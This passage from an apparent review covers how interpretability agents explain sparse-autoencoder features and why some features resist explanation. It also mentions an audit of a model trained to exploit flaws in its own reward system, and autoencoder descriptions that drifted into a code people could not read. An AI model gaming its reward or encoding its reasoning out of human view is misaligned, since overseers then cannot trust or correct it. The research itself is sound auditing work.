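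Claude Opus 5 avoided a similar mistake when looking for a feature that represents cats. One candidate had a strength of 32.92 on a sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill but 44.00 on "Copycat killer", so the agent rejected it, concluding that it detected the letters "cat" rather than the animal. But when looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model submitted one that was stronger on an English translation (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81).

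### When the reference is the weaker answer

The Portuguese task also shows a problem with answer keys. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated Portuguese from the controls perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference (88.75 against 85.00). But the feature's average rank was about 643, compared with 13 for the reference, so it received a rank score of 4 and an overall score of 64, against 95 overall for the reference. Under the rank formula, even a feature ranked 39th out of 131,072 would have received a rank score of only 50.

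The agents' own tests suggest that the reference feature is not specific to the Portuguese language. Its strength was 20.96 on a Portuguese passage, 33.67 on an English passage about Portuguese, and 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil. Sol's feature was inactive on the English passage. The reference feature still received the full selectivity score because its strength was at most 13.0 on the benchmark's own controls and at least 14.4 on the Portuguese sentences. I think Sol's choice was the better answer to the question it was asked.

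On property listings, two features that agents chose had steering scores of 90.0 and 94.4, while the reference scored 39.4. This win is less convincing because 32.5% and 52.5% of the answers steered with those features, respectively, were broken or badly repetitive, which the steering score doesn't measure.

The steering comparison is also uneven. Tan and colleagues kept the strength for each reference feature fixed, but tuned the strength for every alternative on five practice prompts. Tuning should help the agents, but the researchers searched only strengths near or below the reference's and required the practice answers to stay coherent, which they did not require of the reference. The net effect could favor either the agents or the reference.

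### Repeating six published analyses

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with researchers' published explanations. The team collected six published circuit analyses and asked the agent to work out what each component does. Most of the components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens. The best-known circuit is the one GPT-2 Small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had sorted its 18 heads into six groups, including one that detects the repeated name and another that copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

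The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. For each head, it could check which tokens the head attends to, project the head's output onto the vocabulary, or replace that output with its value from another prompt and see how the prediction changed. GPT-5 then matched the agent's description to one of the published descriptions. A single-pass system, also running on Claude Opus 4.1, used a fixed set of results from the same tools.

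The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. It did about as well as the single pass, and neither consistently matched the experts.

This is weak evidence that the experiments were useless, because the scoring was coarse. Each circuit had only two to seven published descriptions, so a rough description could often be matched to the right one, and a more accurate description earned no extra credit. The agent also got no credit for testing its ideas on new kinds of prompt. For example, it replaced the people in the Mary and John sentence with a company and a client, to see whether a head tracked grammar or the idea of giving.

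Some of the disagreements came from problems with the human findings. An earlier paper had labelled one attention head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's tests did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

They had similar doubts about 40 heads in a larger model. An earlier paper had described these heads as fetching the right object when a prompt lists what is in several boxes. Over 500 prompts, the share of cases in which a head attended most to the correct object ranged from 2% to 90%, and it was below half for 28 of the 40 heads. Attention alone doesn't show what a head does, but one label for all 40 looks too simple. An agent that described the heads more accurately could have scored lower because its answer differed from the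 experts' label.

### Answers the model may have remembered

Another weakness of a published answer key is that it may be in the model's training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary and John circuit without letting it run experiments. It listed the groups of heads with their numbers and roles, and most of the details were right. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the analysis.

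This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task and seldom used the original paper's terms. Its answers were also imperfect, even though it had effectively seen the correct ones. With the boxes task, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit, but it could still guess the general outline from one example prompt, without running any experiments.

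To find out how much the experiments mattered, the team corrupted the results before Claude saw them. Each result became a mixture,

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}.$$

Claude's performance fell sharply once $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so it was using the evidence. If it had relied on memory alone, the noise should have made little difference. Below that level performance barely fell, which is harder to interpret, because Claude could have been relying on memory or still finding the pattern in the noisy outputs. For example, if a head's output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, then at $\alpha = 0.7$ "Mary" keeps about 0.27 and a random word gets 0.63. The random word changes from prompt to prompt but the correct name keeps appearing, so a careful reader could still find the pattern.

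### Keys that don't depend on past findings

An expert answer key can contain only what people have found, even if no model has read it. If an agent explains a component that the experts could not, the key has no entry for it. If the experts' explanation is wrong, a better one counts as a mistake. Expert keys can therefore be used to measure how well agents repeat human work, but not whether agents can explain something that people could not.

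In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on past findings by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. Each transformer's program supplies the right answer for each component. One program tracks what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The team left out two versions of the Mary and John task because of the risk of memorisation.

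Their agent chose the right role from five options for up to 79% of components, depending on the model behind it. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. The agent described the overall task correctly for up to 83% of circuits. Testing seemed to help, unlike in the six published analyses. When the team removed the step in which the agent tests its hypothesis, accuracy on the overall task fell by 1 to 14 percentage points.

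They also ran Claude Code on 31 of the circuits. It identified the task as often as their own agent did when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that an agent ran a good experiment, even when the answer key is reliable. These keys also contain only mechanisms that a person could write as a program, so they can't include anything beyond human understanding.

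### Swapping components with the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. A head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it copies (OV). The team swapped each set separately, for every pair of heads in a circuit, and defined the distance between two heads as

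$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the swap changed the model's next-token probabilities. It is zero if nothing changed.

The agent sorted the heads into groups by the job it thought they did, so heads in the same group should be close together. The silhouette score measures whether they are. For a head whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, the score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the head is closer on average to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score over all heads for the five circuits the team tested this way.

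| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups always scored higher than random ones, which suggests that the test measures something real. An agent can also outscore the experts on this test. For acronyms, an agent's grouping scored 0.30, compared with the experts' 0.16, but this was the best of many runs, and the circuit has only eight heads.

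The test has a serious gap because it checks the groups but not the descriptions. An agent could sort the heads perfectly and still be wrong about what every group does. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also look interchangeable, even if their functions differ.

### Could the test work on features?

The obvious adaptation is to let two features in the same SAE exchange directions, so that each writes what the other normally writes. With strengths $f_i$ and $f_j$ and directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$, the swap changes the reconstruction by

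$$(f_i - f_j)(\mathbf{d}_j - \mathbf{d}_i).$$

Swapping two features makes a small change only if they are about equally strong at the same time or have nearly the same direction. Few pairs would meet either condition. A head that copies names can copy any name, so another such head can replace it, but features are more specific. A feature for "January" and one for "February" might play the same role in a model, but swapping them would make the model treat January as February.

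Near-duplicates are easier to find in separate SAEs trained on the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) replaced groups of features in a small SAE with similar ones from a larger SAE, and found that the reconstruction improved on average. They matched features by direction. Researchers could instead match features that an agent explained in the same way, then check whether swapping them does less damage than swapping random pairs. This would test whether features with the same explanation do the same thing, without requiring a person to interpret them.

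Researchers can also use an explanation to predict how swapping features will change the model's output. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, did this with groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". Fixed rules, not an agent, sorted the active features into groups with labels such as "Texas" and "Austin". The researchers then took a prompt about a city in another state, suppressed the groups for that state and amplified those for Texas. If the labels were right, the answer should change to "Austin".

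It did so for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic groups, 38 with groups that people had labelled, and none with random features. People had labelled only the Texas example, so the groups to suppress were automatic in both cases. The method worked less well for the first names of painters, where it redirected 18.9% of answers, compared with 1.1% for random features.

An agent could get credit on a test like this for explaining a feature that people had failed to explain, because the test checks the agent's prediction against the model's output. But the prediction has to be specific. It is easy to check whether the answer changes to Austin, but much less clear what should happen when someone swaps in a feature for conceptual parallelism. A failed swap also doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, because a feature's effect can vary with the text, as Hoang and colleagues found.

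## Why some features stay hard to explain

Some features would be hard to explain no matter how well an agent chose its test texts. An SAE can combine unrelated patterns in one feature, or split one pattern across several. A feature can also respond to a regular pattern that people have no word for. These causes should produce different test results, so an agent that fails to explain a feature may still find out why.

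### Mixed meanings

SAEs reduce the mixing of patterns that makes neurons hard to interpret. But training favours separating two patterns only when doing so makes the reconstruction more accurate or sparser, so some features remain polysemantic.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested Anthropic's claims that SAEs produce interpretable features and that researchers can steer a model with them. They defined a feature as representing coffee only if it reliably activates on text about coffee and changing it changes the role of coffee in the output. They used open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B because outsiders can't inspect Claude 3 Sonnet, the model in Anthropic's main study.

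Like Anthropic, the researchers could extract features and steer with them. But the effects of steering varied with the layer, the strength and the context, features with similar themes were hard to tell apart, and some features activated in unexpected places. They conclude that current methods often aren't reliable enough for safety work, and that the field should focus on predicting and controlling a model's output.

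A feature that is active on both "coffee" and "coffins" could have several explanations. These invented tests would help to separate three of them:

| Test text | Coffee as a drink, plus noise | Words that begin with "coff" | Two meanings, coffee and funerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She ordered an espresso" | active | inactive | active |
| "The king's coffers were empty" | inactive | active | inactive |
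| "The mourners walked behind the hearse" | inactive | inactive | active |

If the feature is active only on "coffers", the label "coffee" was wrong, but the feature has a simple explanation that people can understand. It would still fail Ronge and colleagues' definition because it doesn't represent coffee. Their critique is therefore a stronger argument against trusting a feature's label than against the idea that people can understand features. They also assume that results from one model's SAEs carry over to another's.

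Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply. But Bricken and colleagues had already conceded part of the point in 2023, when they wrote that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations". Ronge and colleagues quote this passage.

A truly polysemantic feature should be active on two kinds of text but not on other texts that share whatever the two have in common. This is hard for an agent to establish, because it may not test for the right common property. InterpAgent's flag for polysemantic features has this weakness. So did Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent when it investigated feature 7, which it took to be polysemantic but human researchers explained with a single grammatical rule.

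### General features with exceptions

An SAE can also make a simple pattern look irregular. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on words beginning with "S". It detects them well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses), but it is inactive on "short", where a narrower feature for that word is active instead.

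They call this absorption, and it follows from the penalty on active features. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $\mathbf{p}$ and "short" by a direction $\mathbf{c}$, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. On the word "short", the activations contain $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. The SAE can reproduce this with two features or with one:

$$\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c} \;=\; 1\cdot\mathbf{p} + 1\cdot\mathbf{c} \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

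Both versions are exact, but the single feature lowers the sum of strengths from 2 to about 1.41. To get this lower sum, the SAE has to turn off the "S" feature whenever the word is "short". Encoder weights of $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}$ would do this, since they give 1 on other words with "S" and $(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c})\cdot(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}) = 0$ on "short".

Chanin and colleagues saw the same arrangement in a toy experiment with four known patterns. The SAE learned one feature for each pattern when the patterns appeared independently. But when one pattern appeared only together with another, the broader feature did not activate on those cases, and the narrower feature included the broader feature's direction.

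In Gemma, the researchers also checked that the "short" feature carries the missing information. They trained a simple classifier to recognise words starting with "S" from the model's activations, which gave them a direction for that concept. The "short" feature is only about a fifth as closely aligned with this direction as the "S" feature is, but on the word "short" it activates about five times as strongly as the "S" feature usually does, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for "S" as the word's first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first took the "S" component out of the feature's direction.

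They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if the general features are completely inactive and one narrow feature clearly dominates. The evidence comes from first letters, which are unusually clear-cut, so it is unclear how often a feature for, say, dishonesty has similar gaps. *Tree SAE* (2026), a paper on learning hierarchies of features, still uses the first-letter test to measure absorption.

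An agent would first notice that its positive tests fail on the same words each time. It might wrongly reject the explanation "words beginning with S", or keep adding exclusions to it. To identify absorption, it would have to look up which other features are active on the failed words, compare their directions with that of the general feature, and remove them one at a time. Most of the agents described so far examine one feature at a time, so they would miss absorption. Absorption could be why SAGE's explanation included "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excluded "hamster" and "Amsterdam", although nobody has checked.

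The explanation is short once found ("words beginning with S, except those that another feature covers"), but a person can't use it to make predictions without a list of the exceptions.

Ordinary splitting causes less trouble. In another of Gemma's SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a capital "L" and one for tokens that start with a lowercase "l". Each is easy to explain, and together they detect the letter much better than either does alone.

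Larger SAEs also combine patterns that smaller ones keep apart. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE needs six features, and two of them are active on a blue square. A larger one can have nine, including one for blue squares, so that only one is active at a time. To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 features in a GPT-2 SAE. It split the direction of a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital "E". A feature for the Android operating system had parts for mobile phones and operating systems, but also for Californian cities.

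The results of this test are tentative because the second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini could pick the right feature from five 73% of the time. If the decomposition is roughly right, "Android" could explain well when that feature is active but not explain some of its effects on the output.

### Features that are active much of the time

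Some features are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. Their top examples have little in common, and the features are active in so many places that contrasts are hard to find. If a feature were active on a random 10% of tokens, about 97% of 32-token passages would contain at least one active token ($1 - 0.9^{32}$). Real activations come in clusters, so the figure would be lower, but testing whether a passage activates the feature would still reveal little.

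The density of these features seems to come from the model's activations, although researchers had suspected it was a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the part of the activations that the dense features represent, then trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned very few dense features. They did not see this effect when they removed the part that an equal number of ordinary features represent.

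They then sorted many of the dense features into classes:

| Class | What the features track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in a particular text | Steering brings out that topic |
| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the model is about the next token | Removing the feature changes the uncertainty |
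| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted, or most suppressed, tokens share it |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | AUROC of about 0.8 for many features |
| Principal component | The main direction in which activations vary | Alignment with that direction, but no clear meaning |

The agents described earlier would fail to explain several of these features for ordinary reasons. For example, SAGE's test sentences would be too short to reveal position features. An agent would need to use whole documents and compare the feature's activation strength with each token's position.

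The nullspace features are even harder to explain. People can't find a pattern in the text that activates them, and the tokens they promote are mostly rare strings that the model hardly learned. Sun and colleagues explained a pair of these features by removing the pair and measuring how the spread of next-token probabilities changed. The effect shrank when they held the model's final rescaling step fixed, which suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through that step. An agent could run the same experiment, but it would first have to consider that a feature might affect confidence without favouring any particular token.

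Context-binding features are hard to explain because what they distinguish seems to change from text to text. Features 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 seem to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for its buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers steered this pair, a judge could usually match the result to examples from the same text, and called only 4.3% of cases unclear. When the examples came from other texts, the judge called 71.1% unclear.

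An agent that studied the casino text would find a good explanation, but its next tests would refute it. Sun and colleagues suggest that the features work like slots that hold the current topic. If so, a sentence can describe what the features do but can't name their topic, because they have no fixed topic. The researchers couldn't rule out that the features instead represent a very abstract property. The pairs they report in detail are also the ones that responded best to steering.

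Fewer than half of the dense features have an explanation so far. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of ordinary features, but the classes that now have explanations once looked just as hard to interpret from their examples.

### Quantities spread over several features

Feature strengths can't be negative. If the model uses a single direction for a quantity $z$ that can be positive or negative, an SAE needs two features to represent it, with strengths like

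$$f_+ = \max(0, z), \qquad f_- = \max(0, -z).$$

Many dense features do form such pairs. For each feature $i$, Sun and colleagues searched for the feature $j$ that gives the highest value of

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos\!\left(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j\right)\cos\!\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j\right),$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is a feature's encoder weights and $\mathbf{d}$ its direction. Two features that point in opposite directions on both measures score close to 1, since the two negative cosines multiply to a positive number. (Two identical features would too, but the researchers found none.) Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Explaining one member of such a pair separately is like explaining "above average" without knowing what is being averaged.

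Cyclic quantities need larger groups of features. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which a cluster of features represents the days of the week as a circle. Suppose the days are evenly spaced, about 51 degrees apart, and a feature pointing at Wednesday is active when the cosine of the angle to a day exceeds 0.5. Its strength would be 1 on Wednesday and 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday, and it would be inactive on the other days. People can make sense of this because they know the order of the week. With an unfamiliar circle, the same feature would seem to respond to three unrelated things.

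An agent could detect a group of features by changing a quantity in small steps and recording several features at once. The strengths of features in the group should rise and fall in sequence, with overlaps. Guessing which quantity to vary is the hard part.

Sometimes even the individual directions are arbitrary. Sun and colleagues point out that when several dense quantities are nearly always present together, an SAE can reconstruct them just as well with features that mix them. Each feature would then be meaningless on its own, although the group would carry all the right information. No test of a single feature would reveal this, so an agent would need to search for combinations of features that behave more simply. It is unclear how many features belong to such groups, because there are still few clear examples.

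### Is the limit in the SAE or the scorer?

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that splitting, absorption and polysemanticity limit how well anyone can explain a feature. Their main evidence is that scores fall as features become less tied to one word. They measured each feature's concentration, meaning the share of its activations that comes from its most common token, and averaged the detection, fuzzing and embedding scores for each group:

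| Share from the most common token | Features | Researchers | Agent | Delphi | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

The best score falls by 14.9 points from the top row to the bottom. The pattern is fairly consistent across methods, but three of the groups have only five features each, so one or two unusual features could change a group's average by several points.

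Long, careful explanations that confuse the judge can't be the only cause of the fall in scores, since Delphi's explanations also score 13.3 points lower on the most diffuse features than on the most concentrated ones. But diffuse features would be harder for the judge even if the SAE worked perfectly, so their low scores aren't good evidence of a poor SAE. The judge can apply the explanation "the word 'dashboard'" just by looking for that word, but to apply a correct explanation of a feature for parallel ideas, it has to understand how the parts of each passage relate. High scores at the top of the table aren't good evidence of SAE quality either, because Heap and colleagues found that features tied to single words score well even in random networks.

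The researchers' scores suggest that the scorer has a large effect. On the five most concentrated features, where more than half of each feature's activity comes from a single token, the researchers' explanations scored 21.6 points below the agent's. It is unlikely that specialists with full access to Neuronpedia failed to understand so many of these features. The style of an explanation apparently affects its score more than the difference between the most and least concentrated features does.

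Parkhamchuk and Payne also compare broad explanations of two different features. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39% and 68%. They take this to mean that even the best explanations of some features will score lower. But almost every passage contains function words, so the second explanation would be a poor way to predict when a feature activates, whatever the feature was like.

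They call their evidence weak, and that seems right. A control could test whether the limit comes from the scorer or from the SAE and its explanations. Researchers could create artificial features with known rules, some based on a single word and others on context, and give the judge the correct rule each time. If the judge still scored only about 77% on the context-based features, the scorer would be the limit. If it scored 95%, the scorer would explain only a small part of the shortfall, and the rest would come from the SAE or the explanations.

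### Concepts without words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the difficulty lies in language. In their view, people and machines divide the world up differently, so researchers who describe a machine's concept with a familiar word tend to overestimate how closely it matches the human one. They propose using new words instead. For example, a feature that roughly tracks sentiment would get its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

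In one trial, researchers added new words to a language model by training only the vectors that represent those words. One word controlled the length of answers. Another stood for the model's own concept of a good response, and the kinds of answers that word produced gave some indication of that concept.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), the researchers trained a new word to make Gemma 3 4B answer in one sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". This seemed wrong, but asking for "a lack answer" did make the responses much shorter, as *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. They suggest that a description could score well with a language model judge but mean nothing to a person.

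Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words, but they mostly accept that people can describe new things with old ones. They write that a long description may exist for any concept, but that using it would be as cumbersome as having to define "house" every time one mentioned a house. Their argument is therefore mainly about convenience, and doesn't show that there are concepts people can't understand.

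Chess provides better evidence about what people can learn. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters learned from example positions, so nobody had to put the concepts into words. The concepts were new to people, but because the grandmasters could learn them, they were not alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

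Hewitt and colleagues note, however, that each student had won a world championship, and argue that people can learn only what lies slightly beyond their current understanding. A specialist in formal semantics might be able to learn a concept that an average annotator could not.

There is also some evidence that strong chess networks move away from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or it may be less useful there to keep the familiar ones in a readable form.

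All this makes it risky to limit explanations to a sentence. A limit like Jin and colleagues' 30 words suits a website where people browse thousands of features. But it will make a feature look uninterpretable if explaining it takes a paragraph, or if people could learn it from examples but not from a definition.

When a feature is hard to explain briefly, an agent could write a longer description, or a set of paired texts in which a small change turns the feature on or off. People could practise on these with feedback. If they could then predict whether the feature activates on new passages, they would have learned the pattern, even if they couldn't state it. If neither people nor models improved with more material, the difficulty would more likely come from a poorly formed feature.

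### Doing without the SAE

If an SAE divides a model's activity badly, better explanations of its features won't help much. Two projects from 2026 explain activations directly instead.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, gave an agent a searchable database in place of an SAE. It holds about 26 million activations from 3,900 documents, each with the surrounding text. Their agent, HARP, receives an activation $\mathbf{a}$ but not the text it came from. It retrieves similar activations, guesses a theme from their texts, and averages some of them to get a direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 for that theme. Then it removes the theme,

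$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{u},$$

and searches again with what remains. On a passage about music, this produced separate themes for the song's content, the artists, the charts, the visuals and the production credits. The agent can also write contrasting sentences of its own to make a direction more precise.

The researchers compared HARP with an SAE and with a question-answering activation oracle on Gemma 2 9B.

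| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, with only near misses as negatives | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering towards the concept, overall rating | 0.20 | not tested | 0.02 |
| Guessing a secret word the model hints at | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Guessing the user's gender as the model assumes it | 94% | 91% | 72% |

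HARP beat the SAE on every task, and in a further test it found more of the main concepts in bills and encyclopedia articles. Balasubramanian and Feizi list "SAE-based agents" among the methods they compared with HARP, but the SAE never had an agent that could run experiments. For some tasks, a fixed procedure selected features and passed their labels to a language model. For detection, the score was just the highest strength of one feature.

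The SAE features' AUROC of 0.704 in the detection test may reflect wrong labels as much as bad features. The ten concepts came from a benchmark that takes its definitions from automatic explanations of SAE features. The test measured how well each feature detects what its own label describes, while HARP could build a new direction from that description. Someone who picks a feature by its label gets a poor detector in either case, but a better explanation could fix a wrong label.

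HARP did poorly on bills until the researchers added legal documents to the database. It can't isolate concepts that need several steps of computation, or combinations that no single direction captures. Because it names a theme by reading retrieved texts, it would also struggle with a concept that leaves no visible theme in them.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders go further, replacing the list of features with text. In the version that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe, one copy of the language model turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a few paragraphs, and another turns the paragraphs back into an activation $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which the researchers report as

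$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This avoids both the fixed dictionary and the one-sentence limit. In an audit of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in its own reward system, SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Agents with the text explanations could find that idea, even without access to the model's training data. However, the system had started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some of the relevant knowledge.

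The explanations contain many false details. One explanation, for a text about Korean historical records, included a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specifics, or when they recur on neighbouring tokens. They advise using the explanations to form hypotheses and checking these by other means, which an agent could do.

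Both projects explain one activation at a time, not what a particular SAE feature means. If they work well, the meaning of individual features matters less. Concepts without words would still be a problem for the text-based method, because its reconstruction leaves out anything it can't put into text. The missing 20% to 40% of the variance could contain such concepts, or just details that nobody would bother to write down.

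The training objective doesn't require the text to be readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept it readable by first training both copies of the model on ordinary summaries. In some early runs without this step, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. The second copy could still use these descriptions, but they were in a code that people couldn't read. The concepts they described may still have been ones people could understand.
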